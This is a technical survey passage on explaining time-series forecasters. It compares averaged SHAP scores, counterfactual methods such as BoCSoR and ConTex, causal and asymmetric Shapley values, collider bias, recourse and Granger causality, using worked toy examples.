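*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) reports that TreeSHAP's developers suggested the average absolute Shapley value as a global importance score, and questions whether values that measure an input's influence on single predictions can also measure its importance. Analysts drop the signs because signed Shapley values cancel out across a dataset, as *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) points out.

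For forecaster A, which predicts lag 1, the average absolute marginal values are 0.80 for lag 1 and 0 for lag 2. For B, which predicts the average of the two lags, they are 0.40 and 0.40. The two forecasters make nearly the same predictions, but their marginal values still differ after averaging over the whole series. The conditional averages are closer, at 0.50 and 0.36 for A and 0.42 for both lags for B.

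Averaging also creates a problem of its own. Suppose two forecasters use the season and the temperature to predict how far power demand will be above or below its average. The season is summer or winter, the weather is warm or cool for the season, and all four combinations are equally common. In forecaster D, warm weather adds 1 GW in summer, when people run air conditioning, and subtracts 1 GW in winter, when they need less heating. Cool weather does the reverse. In forecaster E, warm weather and summer each add 0.5 GW, and cool weather and winter each subtract 0.5 GW, regardless of the other input.

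| | Warm summer | Cool summer | Warm winter | Cool winter | Average absolute value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D: forecast | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | |
| D: Shapley value of temperature | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: Shapley value of season | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E: forecast | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | |
| E: Shapley value of temperature | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| E: Shapley value of season | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

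Forecasters D and E both have a global score of 0.5 for each input, but they predict opposite effects of a January warm spell on demand. On warm days, temperature's individual Shapley value in D is 0.5 in summer and −0.5 in winter, while in E it is 0.5 in both seasons. Plotting these values by season would show the difference.

Other averages don't separate D from E either. *CIMLA* (2023) uses the root mean square, because in a linear model with independent, standardised inputs it equals the size of each coefficient. It is again 0.5 for every input in D and E. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs, have a clearer meaning than local Shapley values because they can be read as percentages. They are 50% for each input in both forecasters.

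Averaging absolute Shapley values also hides the effects of rare events. If a holiday flag adds 10 to the forecast on 1 day in 100, its average absolute Shapley value is about 0.2, the same as for an input that moves the forecast up or down by 0.2 every day. A planner would want to distinguish these cases, but can't do so from the average alone.

Even a score of exactly zero doesn't prove that a model ignores an input. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose data lie on a ring. The output varies with the first input, but that input's marginal Shapley value is zero at every point on the ring. They chose the model's outputs away from the ring, where marginal SHAP also evaluates it, so that the contributions cancelled.

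To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. They prove that a small score on the shuffled data justifies dropping the input. The test is very conservative for lagged inputs, because shuffling destroys the autocorrelation. The fault filter in forecaster C, which is otherwise a copy of A, would trigger on 29% of shuffled rows but only about 0.08% of real ones. Lag 2 would then get a sizeable score for behaviour that almost never occurs in real data. A high score is therefore weak evidence about an input's role in ordinary forecasts.

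### Counting single-feature reversals with BoCSoR

BoCSoR, short for Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio, builds its global score from counterfactuals. Alfeo and colleagues designed it for classifiers, on the assumption that the important features are those that decide the class of borderline cases. It has four steps:

1. For each case in one class, measure the distance to the nearest case in the other class. Keep the cases whose distance falls below a chosen percentile.
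2. For each of these boundary cases, find its nearest neighbours in the other class and place evenly spaced points on the line to each neighbour. Of the points that the model assigns to the other class, take the closest as the counterfactual.
3. Start from the counterfactual and restore one feature to its original value, leaving the rest changed. If the class flips back, count that feature as relevant. Repeat for every feature.
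4. Score each feature by how often it was relevant across the boundary cases.

Suppose an alarm goes off when the forecast from A or B exceeds 1. In a boundary case both lags are 1.1, and in its counterfactual both are 0.95. With A, restoring lag 1 to 1.1 sets off the alarm again and restoring lag 2 does not, so only lag 1 counts. With B, restoring either lag raises the forecast to 1.025, so both count. BoCSoR therefore distinguishes A from B much as marginal SHAP does, and a monthly refit could change its ranking just as abruptly.

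It does have one advantage over marginal SHAP on autocorrelated inputs. Restoring a lag here creates a gap of only 0.15 between neighbouring values, which is ordinary for this series and far too small to trigger C's fault filter. Lag 2 would therefore get almost no credit in C.

The spacing of the points in step 2 affects which lags count. If the closest point in the other class had been (0.85, 0.85), restoring one lag would have brought B's forecast to only 0.975. Neither lag would have counted, even though B uses only those two. In general, when n lags have equal weight and move together, restoring one flips the class only if the original forecast was more than n − 1 times as far above the threshold as the counterfactual forecast is below it. A ten-lag average would fail this test even with the finer counterfactual, because restoring one lag would raise the forecast only from 0.95 to 0.965.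 With extremely fine spacing, a lag with a tiny weight counts as often as one with a large weight.

BoCSoR can miss information that several near-duplicate inputs share. *TempShap* had addressed the same weakness in one-at-a-time deletion by revealing the inputs in many different orders and averaging the results.

### What the BoCSoR tests establish

Alfeo and colleagues first used artificial data with five informative features and ten more that combined the informative ones with increasing noise. In a second dataset, they duplicated the two most important and the two least important features. On each dataset, they tested a neural network, a Gaussian process classifier, and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

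BoCSoR and SHAP scores were positively correlated throughout. They differed most for features that were strongly correlated with others. On the second dataset, BoCSoR tended to score important duplicated features higher than SHAP did, and unimportant ones the same or lower. Alfeo and colleagues interpret this as robustness to correlation.

The brain data came from more than a thousand people who were scanned while they looked at faces or shapes, or watched animations. The researchers correlated the activity over time of each pair of 246 brain regions, which gave 246 · 245 / 2 = 30,135 features. They explained CatBoost, which was 73% accurate on the emotion task and 80% accurate on the social task. BoCSoR highlighted connections involving visual and face-processing areas, which fits earlier neuroscience. In the emotion task, BoCSoR and SHAP again disagreed mainly on highly correlated features,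 but this pattern was not clear in the social task.

The gain in speed is the clearest result. Average times in seconds were:

| Data | SHAP | BoCSoR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First artificial dataset | 41.7 | 1.3 |
| Second artificial dataset | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| Brain scans, emotion task | 2,604 | 185 |
| Brain scans, social task | 2,618 | 170 |

The evidence for robustness is weaker because the artificial data provide an expected order of importance but no correct magnitudes. If a model can use either of two identical features, nothing in the data determines whether each should get full credit or half. So when a method scores the duplicates higher than SHAP does, we can't tell whether its scores are more accurate.

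BoCSoR's scores also exclude any selected boundary case for which it finds no counterfactual. With ten points on each line, it found counterfactuals for 88% of the boundary cases in the emotion task and 86% in the social task.

In a follow-up study, *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi asked experts at a maker of tissue-paper machines to rate each feature's importance as low, medium or high. BoCSoR's scores matched the experts' ratings better than SHAP's did in most configurations. But experts rate what matters in the factory, which may differ from what the model learned.

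None of this work involves forecasting. The brain recordings were time series, but the features were correlations computed over the whole recording, so no lags remained.

### The regression version

BoCSoRr, the version for regression, replaces the class flip with a comparison of distances. In *Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure*, Alfeo and Cimino look for pairs of records with similar inputs but very different target values. They copy one feature at a time from the second record into the first. A feature counts as relevant if the resulting prediction is closer to the second record's prediction than to the first's.

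A feature must therefore move the prediction more than halfway on its own to score above zero. This is a demanding rule for lagged inputs. If a model averages the last six daily values and all six lags change by the same amount, each one moves the forecast only a sixth of the way, so all six score zero.

Alfeo and Cimino tested BoCSoRr only on a decision tree, and compared it with the counterfactual generator DiCE, not with SHAP. On artificial data with 5 informative features out of 15, BoCSoRr correctly classified 95% of features as important or unimportant, against 88% for DiCE. On about 440 records of tissue-paper production, with expert ratings as the reference, BoCSoRr scored 66% and DiCE 58%. The experts rated only 3 of the 10 features important, so a random ranking would average 58%, which is the same as DiCE's score and only slightly below BoCSoRr's.

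BoCSoRr's ranking agreed much more closely with the tree's built-in importances on the factory data, with a rank correlation of 0.73 against 0.23. It also took about half as long. The researchers chose its two main settings by trying values and picking ones that balanced these same measures well, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

### ConTex learns one function for every window

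ForecastCF starts a new search for every window. ConTex, by Voets and colleagues, trains a single network that takes any window and any target band and returns a counterfactual in one pass. The forecaster stays fixed.

The network has two encoders. The first is a convolutional network that summarises the pattern around each past time step as h. The second encodes the target, using the band's centre, width and slope along with the current forecast, and supplies γ and β, which adjust each summary to h · (1 + γ) + β. The same window can therefore lead to different changes for different targets.

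Two output heads use the result. The first gives each time step a mask value m between 0 and 1, which determines where to change the history. The second gives a signed strength s, which determines by how much. The counterfactual is x + m · s. Training penalises the forecast's distance from the centre of the band, forecast steps outside the band, the total size of the changes, and masks that are spread out or have values not close to 0 or 1.

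Voets and colleagues tested ConTex with four neural forecasters on four datasets. The table gives the range across forecasters, with ForecastCF for comparison:

| Dataset | Past and future steps | Forecast steps in band, ConTex | Forecast steps in band, ForecastCF | Past values unchanged, ConTex | Past values unchanged, ForecastCF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash withdrawals, daily | 168, 56 | 68–99% | 32–62% | 25–58% | 27–46% |
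| Electricity, hourly | 288, 96 | 94–96% | 62–76% | 45–77% | 26–28% |
| Tourism, monthly | 72, 24 | 76–84% | 38–49% | 41–70% | 28–43% |
| M4 competition, daily | 42, 14 | 97–100% | 71–85% | 95–98% | 69–86% |

ConTex reached the target more often than ForecastCF in all 16 combinations and left the most values unchanged in 14. The M4 targets were easy, since nearly half of the existing forecasts already lay fully inside the easiest flat band. ConTex usually made larger changes to the values it altered. With the N-HiTS forecaster on cash withdrawals, its counterfactuals were an average distance of 16.0 from the original history, compared with 4.1 for ForecastCF.

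ConTex took up to about 70 minutes to train and then 0.007 seconds per window. ForecastCF averaged between 16 and 108 seconds on the cash-withdrawal data, depending on the target.

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to classifiers. Its network learns by trial and error to alter a compressed version of each series. Across 13 datasets, the alterations changed the predicted class in about 95% of cases on average. This network too made larger total changes than methods that search case by case, but its altered series looked more like real ones.

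### Does a shared function describe the forecaster?

Voets and colleagues describe ConTex as learning a global intervention policy, and its masks suggest general patterns. On the smooth M4 series, the masks concentrate on the latest steps, while on the noisier cash withdrawals they spread further back. An analyst could average the masks over many windows to map where changes most easily move the forecast.

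But the masks also depend on how the researchers weight the penalties. They used the same N-HiTS forecaster for cash withdrawals throughout. Changing the weights raised the share of unchanged values from 45% to 76%, while the share of forecast steps in the band fell from 97% to 66%. When the researchers also penalised squared instead of absolute changes, only 7% of values stayed the same.

A mask can leave out a lag that the model uses, as forecasters A and B show. To lower A's forecast by 0.25, ConTex must lower lag 1 by 0.25. To lower B's forecast by the same amount, it could lower lag 1 by 0.5 and leave lag 2 alone. The total change would be no larger than if it lowered both lags by 0.25, and the mask would be more concentrated. The ideal mask for B could therefore be the same as for A, and only the strength would differ. Someone reading the mask would conclude that lag 2 doesn't affect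 B's forecast.

A learned function of this kind shows one reliable way to steer a forecaster. But it is also a neural network, so understanding what it has learned requires a further explanation.

### Changes that work for a whole group

Global and group counterfactual methods look for a few fixed changes that each work for many cases, which makes their explanations easier to read. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) presents one method for finding individual, group and global counterfactuals, but for tabular data rather than time series. "Group-based" can also refer to groups of inputs. *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (2026), for example, groups sensors rather than cases.

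*GALACTIC* (Fragkathoulas, Palpanas, Psaroudaki and Pitoura, 2026) finds shared changes for clusters of time series. It computes individual counterfactuals for a representative sample of each cluster and keeps the changes as candidates. It then chooses a small set of them by description length, which includes a penalty for each change, based on its size and the number of time steps it alters, and a larger penalty for each series that no chosen change moves out of its cluster. A candidate is added only if it moves enough additional series out of their cluster to offset its own penalty.

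Coverage fell when the series had to share a set of changes. On a heartbeat dataset, individual counterfactuals moved 95% of the series to another cluster, but the shared set moved 59%. On CBF, an artificial benchmark, the figures were 77% and 39%. Across the ten datasets in the main comparison, the shared sets covered between 39% and 100% of the series.

Averaging individual changes worked much worse. As a baseline, Fragkathoulas and colleagues grouped the changes found by another method, Glacier, and averaged each group. These averages covered 0% to 52% of the series, partly because Glacier often found few valid changes. But on a dataset of car outlines, two versions of Glacier moved 69% and 89% of the series with individual changes, while the averaged changes moved 33%. Two changes that each work can cancel out or blur when averaged, much as positive and negative Shapley values do.

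These experiments used known class labels as the clusters and explained a classifier trained to predict those labels, so they don't show how well shared changes would work for a forecast. For B, one shared change is enough because it has the same effect on every window. For D, no single change in temperature raises the forecast in both seasons. A group method would need one change that warms a cool summer day and another that cools a warm winter day. Together, these would show that the effect of temperature reverses between seasons, which averaged SHAP hides.

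### When many local explanations amount to a global one

For some models, the whole formula can be recovered from a collection of local explanations, but not from their average. If the inputs contribute separately and their contributions add up, plotting each input's marginal Shapley value against the input shows its contribution, apart from a constant. For B, both plots are straight lines with a slope of 0.5. For D, the temperature plot splits into two lines, one for each season, which shows that temperature and season interact. But with hundreds of lags, nobody can inspect every plot and every possible split, so analysts fall back on averages.

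Boundary counterfactuals cover less of a forecaster's behaviour because they describe it only around a chosen threshold. With the alarm set at 1, BoCSoR would give practically the same scores to A and to a version of A whose forecasts are capped at 1.5, even though the capped version would predict 1.5 today instead of 2. An analyst could repeat the procedure at several thresholds to see where the scores change.

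Averaged SHAP is useful for a first ranking of inputs, provided the analyst also breaks down the signed values by season or regime. For finding out how to change forecasts in practice, a short list of counterfactual changes that work across many cases is more informative, if it reports the share of cases they cover, because it shows how many cases remain unexplained. Neither summary resolves the ambiguity between correlated lags, because the single-case explanations for A and B already conflict.

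## Why neither method measures causal influence in the world

Every explanation so far, single or combined, comes from changing a forecaster's inputs and recording its outputs. This can show a toy shop's manager how much price contributes to a sales forecast, but the manager usually wants to know how many more toys the shop would sell if it cut the price. Both are causal questions, but the manager's is about customers rather than software.

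*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a "model intervention", which changes one input to a model while the other inputs keep their values, from a "do-intervention", which changes the real-world quantity itself, as in an experiment. In the paper's example, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Entering a higher sales figure raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause drownings.

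### What one change does to A, B and the series

Suppose that each value of the two-lag series really does produce the next one, which is 0.9 times the previous value plus independent noise. Raising a value by 1 when it occurs then raises the following value by 0.9 on average, and the one after that by 0.81. Forecaster A predicts the latest value and forecaster B the average of the last two. The table shows what happens when something rises by 1:

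| What rises by 1 | A's forecast | B's forecast | The series' next value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number entered for lag 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Number entered for lag 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Real value at lag 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Real value at lag 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

If the real value at lag 2 had been 1 higher, lag 1 would also have risen, and A's forecast today would be 0.9 higher. Yet lag 2's marginal Shapley value in A is 0, because A does not use lag 2. Marginal SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals both rely on the first two rows, where only the number entered into the model changes.

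A planner needs the effects in the last column, but neither forecaster reproduces them. B responds too weakly to a real change at lag 1 (0.5 instead of 0.9) and too strongly to one at lag 2 (0.95 instead of 0.81). B still forecasts well because the lags usually move together, so the misplaced weight causes little error until someone deliberately changes one lag.

### Why "interventional SHAP" invites the confusion

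*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) traces the name "interventional" for marginal Shapley values to causal explanations of the prediction algorithm, such as Janzing and colleagues'. An economist who reads that price has an "interventional" value of −3 could easily mistake it for the effect of a price change on sales.

Commercial software also uses the word "intervention." Nixtla, the company behind the forecasting model TimeGPT, uses it for an explanation that replaces one input with its historical average and reruns the forecast. In the company's retail example, the planned promotion raises the forecast by about one unit compared with a typical promotion value. Nixtla warns in its documentation that the real world may respond differently and that the figure isn't a causal estimate.

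SHAP's documentation includes a similar warning. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-developer Scott Lundberg and colleagues, recommends SHAP for explaining what a model does and diagnosing its problems. It describes reading the results as advice on what to change as tempting but mistaken.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but apply the intervention to the real quantities:

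v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Setting one quantity now also shifts whatever it influences, and leaves everything else at its usual distribution. In the two-lag series, setting lag 1 to 2 can't change lag 2, which has already happened, so lag 2 keeps its average of 0. Setting lag 2 to 1.5 raises the expected lag 1 to 1.35. For B this gives

v({1}) = 0.5 · 2 = 1

v({2}) = 0.5 · 1.5 + 0.5 · 1.35 = 1.425

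φ1 = ½ · 1 + ½ · (1.75 − 1.425) = 0.6625

φ2 = ½ · 1.425 + ½ · (1.75 − 1) = 1.0875

B's marginal values were 1 and 0.75, and its conditional values were 1.1125 and 0.6375. Only the causal version gives lag 2 the larger share, because only that version assumes that the earlier value can influence the later one but not the reverse.

Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct and an indirect effect. Lag 2's value of 1.0875 is the sum of 0.75 from its own term in the formula and 0.3375 from raising lag 1. The indirect effect is 0.675 when lag 2 is added first and zero when lag 1 is added first, because lag 1's value is then already set. The average over the two orders is 0.3375.

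For model A, the causal values are 1.325 and 0.675, the same as the conditional values. The 0.675 is a reasonable measure of how much lag 2 contributed to the model's forecast through lag 1, although it looked odd as a description of the model's formula.

Causal Shapley values still describe the forecast rather than the next value of the series. If B responds too strongly to a real change at lag 2, these values include the excess.

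### Different causes can produce the same data

The calculation assumed that each value produces the next. This is plausible for the water level of a reservoir, since water added on Monday is mostly still there on Tuesday. It is less plausible for ice cream sales, which may be high two days running because a heatwave lasts two days. A promotion that raised Monday's sales might not raise Tuesday's at all.

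In the heatwave case a common cause links the lags, so setting one leaves the other at its average. Then v({1}) is 1 and v({2}) is 0.75 for B, and the causal values equal the marginal ones. If two inputs influence each other, the causal values equal the conditional ones. Mutual influence is impossible between two lags, but possible between two covariates such as price and advertising. With a correlation of 0.9 throughout, the causal Shapley values are:

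| What links x1 and x2 | A, x1 | A, x2 | B, x1 | B, x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x2 drives x1 | 1.325 | 0.675 | 0.6625 | 1.0875 |
| A common cause drives both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Each influences the other | 1.325 | 0.675 | 1.1125 | 0.6375 |

All three rows fit the same data equally well. A general theorem in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) supports the point that observations alone usually don't determine what would happen under an intervention. Collecting ten more years of ice cream sales therefore wouldn't show which row applies, but running promotions on randomly chosen days could.

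In the method of Heskes and colleagues, the user arranges the inputs in groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states for each group whether its internal correlations come from a common cause or from mutual influence. This scheme, which *shapr* implements, doesn't require a complete causal diagram, but it can't represent two lags that are correlated partly because one affects the other and partly because they share a cause. Placing lag 2 before lag 1 treats their whole correlation as causal, while putting both in one confounded group treats none of it as causal. In real sales data, the effect of lag 2 on lag 1 may lie between these extremes or outside them. If customers stock up during a promotion and buy less the next day, the effect of one day's sales on the next is negative. If that effect were −0.2, lag 2's causal value in B would be 0.675, below its marginal value.

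Heskes and colleagues applied the method to real data by training a tree model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and specifying that the season influences the weather. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was almost the same, about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. That temperature is cool for October and warm for December. Marginal values were similar for both days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. Causal values attributed more to the season, so the explanations for the two days differed. They consider the causal explanation more natural, but acknowledge that only studies with users could confirm this.

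Some researchers try to learn the diagram from data. In a talk on later extensions of the method, Bucur (2025), one of its developers, lists work by Wang, Zhang and Fu that uses the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to obtain a complete diagram. The algorithm relies on linear relationships and non-normal noise, so it would not help with the two-lag example, which has normal noise.

### Using the order of time

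*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses causal knowledge to restrict the order in which inputs are revealed, instead of changing the value function v. It averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, and computes v with ordinary conditional expectations. This gives up one of Shapley's four conditions, that interchangeable players get equal shares. The "causal Shapley values" in Rozenfeld's objection to conditional values are of this kind.

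Because lags are ordered in time, a natural choice is to reveal the oldest first. With two lags, that leaves only one order. In A, lag 2 gets 1.35 and lag 1 gets 0.65, while in B, lag 2 gets 1.425 and lag 1 gets 0.325. Lag 1's expected value given lag 2 was 1.35, and its actual value was 0.65 higher. Lag 1 gets credit only for this unexpected 0.65, multiplied by its coefficient, and lag 2 gets credit for everything it made predictable.

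The split therefore depends on where the window begins. Suppose the window also included lag 3, with a value of 1. A's forecast would not depend on lag 3, just as it does not depend on lag 2, but lag 3 would still get 0.81 of the forecast, and lag 2's share would fall from 1.35 to 0.54.

Frye and colleagues tested asymmetric Shapley values, the time-ordered version, on a recurrent network that detects epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. The asymmetric values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. To check the result, they trained separate classifiers on longer and longer stretches of the signal, and the gains in accuracy closely matched the asymmetric values.

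The result is useful for deciding how much of a signal to record, but it isn't evidence that the early steps cause anything. A seizure was either under way for the whole second or absent, and no part of the recording was systematically more informative than another. Revealing the steps in reverse order would presumably have shifted the credit to the last steps.

Time order is also easy to mistake for causal order. Monday's sales come before Tuesday's even if a heatwave drives both. An analyst who reveals lags in time order would give lag 2 a share of 1.425 in B, although its causal value under a common cause is 0.75. Heskes and colleagues make the more general criticism that asymmetric Shapley values with ordinary conditioning can't distinguish a common cause from mutual influence.

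They also show that a causal link of zero strength can change the result. In their example, a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When it returns 1, each input has a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 and ½, because knowing only the first input doesn't help predict the output. Causal Shapley values averaged over all orders don't change.

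Asymmetric Shapley values are more convincing when experts agree on the direction of influence. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) applies them to relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer, placing genes before disease state. In a simulation with the same ordering, genes were half as important as disease state under symmetric values and twice as important under asymmetric ones. The assumed order alone reversed the ranking, which is why Frye and colleagues want a domain expert to verify that order first.

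### Collider bias

A good predictive model can give an input a weight with the wrong sign for its causal effect, even if it has no correlation with the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation, glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has no effect on who has the disease.

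A person with a glucose reading of 135 has a 66% probability of diabetes if their breakfast contained 60 g of carbohydrate, but only 0.3% if it contained 100 g, because the larger breakfast already explains the high reading. A model that predicts well must therefore lower its estimate as carbohydrate rises for the same glucose reading, and the Shapley values for carbohydrate are negative for large breakfasts. Someone reading a chart of these values could wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

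Glucose is a collider here, meaning it has two causes, breakfast and diabetes. These are unrelated in the population, but they have a false association, called collider bias, among patients with the same glucose reading.

Forecasting models have the same problem. Suppose power demand rises by 1 GW for every degree above normal. Demand also has an industrial part that carries over from day to day, while unusual temperatures last only one day. Today is 3 degrees warmer than normal and demand is 5 GW above normal, so industry accounts for the other 2 GW. The best forecast for tomorrow is 2 GW above normal, which a model can compute as today's demand minus today's temperature. The marginal Shapley values are 5 for demand and −3 for temperature. The −3 is correct for the formula, but heat doesn't reduce demand. If today had been a degree warmer, demand would also have been 1 GW higher, and the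 forecast would have stayed the same.

Cheng and colleagues work out when a model's response to an input does reveal a direct cause. They prove that it does so if four conditions hold:

1. The independences in the data match those in the causal diagram.
2. The model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly.
3. No input is an effect of the outcome.
4. No relevant variable is unobserved.

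The third condition is easy to meet in forecasting, because past values can't be effects of future ones, but the fourth is harder to meet. In the power example, industrial activity is unobserved, so the model uses today's demand as a proxy for it. The model then shows a false response to today's temperature, because temperature affects that proxy. Cheng and colleagues suggest removing such false causes by checking whether the input is independent of the outcome. This test would catch today's temperature in the invented data, where unusual temperatures last a day. In real data, warm days follow one another, so today's temperature correlates with tomorrow's demand and would pass as a cause.

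Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the input under study differently from the rest, which they call its context. It observes the first and intervenes on the second:

I(Xj) = E[ Y | Xj, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

cc-Shapley then averages these differences over all contexts S with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets a patient's glucose from outside, the reading is no longer evidence about diabetes, so there is nothing for breakfast to explain away. Breakfast then gets an attribution of exactly zero, while glucose keeps its importance. In a second simulation, a high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes under ordinary Shapley values, and cc-Shapley restored the expected direction.

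The remedy requires the causal diagram and assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others. It also needs two fitted models for each combination of input and context, and eight inputs already produce 1,024 combinations. The values generally don't add up to the prediction. Martin and Haufe restrict the method to static data, so applying it to lagged inputs would take further work.

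It also answers a different question from the planner's. It explains the outcome itself rather than a particular forecaster, and it counts any association between the studied input and the outcome, causal or not. Glucose gets a high score, but lowering a patient's glucose doesn't remove the diabetes. Do-Shapley, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, intervenes on every input and comes closest to answering the planner's question. Martin and Haufe note that it gives both glucose and breakfast a score of zero in this example because neither causes diabetes.

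Martin and Haufe also tried the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which again gave breakfast a negative role, and they count this as an error. The result is wrong about diabetes, but it correctly reflects that the model lowers its estimate when someone enters a larger breakfast.

### Counterfactuals and possible actions

A counterfactual search can rely on the same false association. For the patient with a glucose reading of 135 after a 60 g breakfast, raising only the breakfast entry by just over 4 g brings the estimated probability of diabetes below 50%. If the patient had actually eaten the extra 4 g, the glucose reading would have been about 1.7 higher and the estimate would not have changed.

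Lagged inputs pose a difficulty because earlier values may influence later ones. One valid counterfactual for B lowered lag 2 from 1.5 to 0 and kept lag 1 at 2, which brought the forecast to 1.0. In a series where each value produces the next, a real drop of 1.5 at lag 2 would have lowered lag 1 by 1.35, and B would have predicted 0.325. Keeping lag 1 at 2 would have required a second action the next day to push the series back up, and in many systems no such action exists.

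Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, move from counterfactual explanations to interventions. Recourse means something a person could do to obtain a different decision. With a causal model, the search runs over actions instead of edited inputs. For the two-lag series, it works as follows:

1. Find the noise that fits the real history. Lag 1 was 2 and its expected value was 1.35, so the noise was 0.65.
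2. Choose an action, such as setting lag 2 to a lower value.
3. Recompute everything that follows from the action, with the noise unchanged. Setting lag 2 to 0.71 makes lag 1 equal to 0.9 · 0.71 + 0.65 = 1.29.
4. Run the forecaster on the new history, and look for the cheapest action that reaches the target.

The history (1.29, 0.71) gives a forecast of 1.0, so lowering lag 2 by 0.79 is enough. Changing lag 1 alone would require lowering it by 1.5. In ordinary counterfactuals, the two single-lag changes are equally large, which hides the advantage of acting early. For A, an ordinary search would never return a change to lag 2, although lowering lag 2 by 1.11 when it occurred would have reduced A's forecast from 2 to 1.

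Nobody can change yesterday's sales, so this result helps only with planning, such as choosing which day to act in the coming week. The result also depends heavily on the causal model. If a heatwave caused the sales at both lags, lowering lag 2 by 0.79 would not change lag 1, and B's forecast would fall only to 1.36. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen et al., 2020) takes a probabilistic approach to uncertainty about the causal model.

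Recourse that achieves the desired forecast may leave the actual outcome unchanged. In the heatwave case, cutting sales at both lags by 0.75 would bring B's forecast to 1.0, but tomorrow's sales would still depend on the weather. A manager judged by the forecast would benefit, although the shop would have sold less.

The first step in the list also requires more than experiments alone can generally provide. Experiments show what an action does on average, but keeping the noise fixed requires a claim about what would have happened on one particular day. Lee and colleagues place such claims on a separate level above interventions.

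### Granger causality

Forecasters use a concept called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. This measures predictive usefulness. Deliveries of wrapping paper may rise in November, before toy sales rise in December, and so help to predict them, but ordering more paper would not increase toy sales.

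A score of zero doesn't rule out an effect either. Suppose the toy shop sets each day's price by a fixed rule from last week's sales. Past prices then add nothing to a forecast that already uses past sales, even if customers respond strongly to price.

Nixtla offers Granger weights on a documentation page filed under "causal explanations", but says on the same page that the weights are not causal, because something missing from the data may drive both series or the influence may run the other way. In its retail example, promotion ranks first, but Nixtla warns against concluding that more promotions would raise demand.

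The ranking also depends on the measure of predictive usefulness. Nixtla's *Advanced explanations* compares Granger weights, which measure linear relationships, with transfer entropy, which can also detect non-linear ones. On the same year of data, the Granger weights give promotion 86% of the total, temperature 14% and price 0%. Transfer entropy gives price 50%, temperature 45% and promotion 5%.

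TimeGPT can also use these weights to divide a forecast among its inputs. Of the 92 units forecast for the first day of a promotion, the Granger weights attribute 7.43 to the promotion, while the transfer entropy weights attribute 0.39. Nixtla advises users to pick the measure that matches the relationship they are investigating. This advice is reasonable for exploring data, but a manager can't use it to tell whether the promotion sold seven extra units or none.

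### When the question is only about the model

For many faults, a developer debugging a forecaster doesn't need to measure causal influence in the world, because the forecaster is what they are investigating. If a broken thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the temperature entering the power model changes, but the weather and demand do not. Because the model's temperature coefficient is −1, the forecast comes out 3 GW too low. A causal Shapley value that included the effect of real heat on real demand would be the wrong tool for diagnosing this fault.

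Nixtla's *Understanding forecasts* similarly recommends SHAP for explaining an existing forecast, and advises companies to combine explanations with their normal testing before making a major business change.

The reply is weaker when debugging includes judging whether the model has learned something sensible. Cheng and colleagues want experts to compare the inputs a model responds to with the causes they already know, and to trust the model more if they match. In the power example, that comparison would mislead an engineer who knows that heat raises demand. The engineer might treat the negative weight on temperature as a bug and force it to be zero or positive. The model could then no longer separate today's heat from industrial activity, and its forecasts would get worse.

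## Tests of how forecasting models answer what-if questions

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how a model turns its inputs into a forecast. A model is causal if its response to a changed input matches what would happen if someone actually made that change. The marginal Shapley values of forecaster B, the two-lag average, are faithful because they follow exactly from its weights. But B responds too weakly to a real change at lag 1, and improving the explanation cannot correct that.

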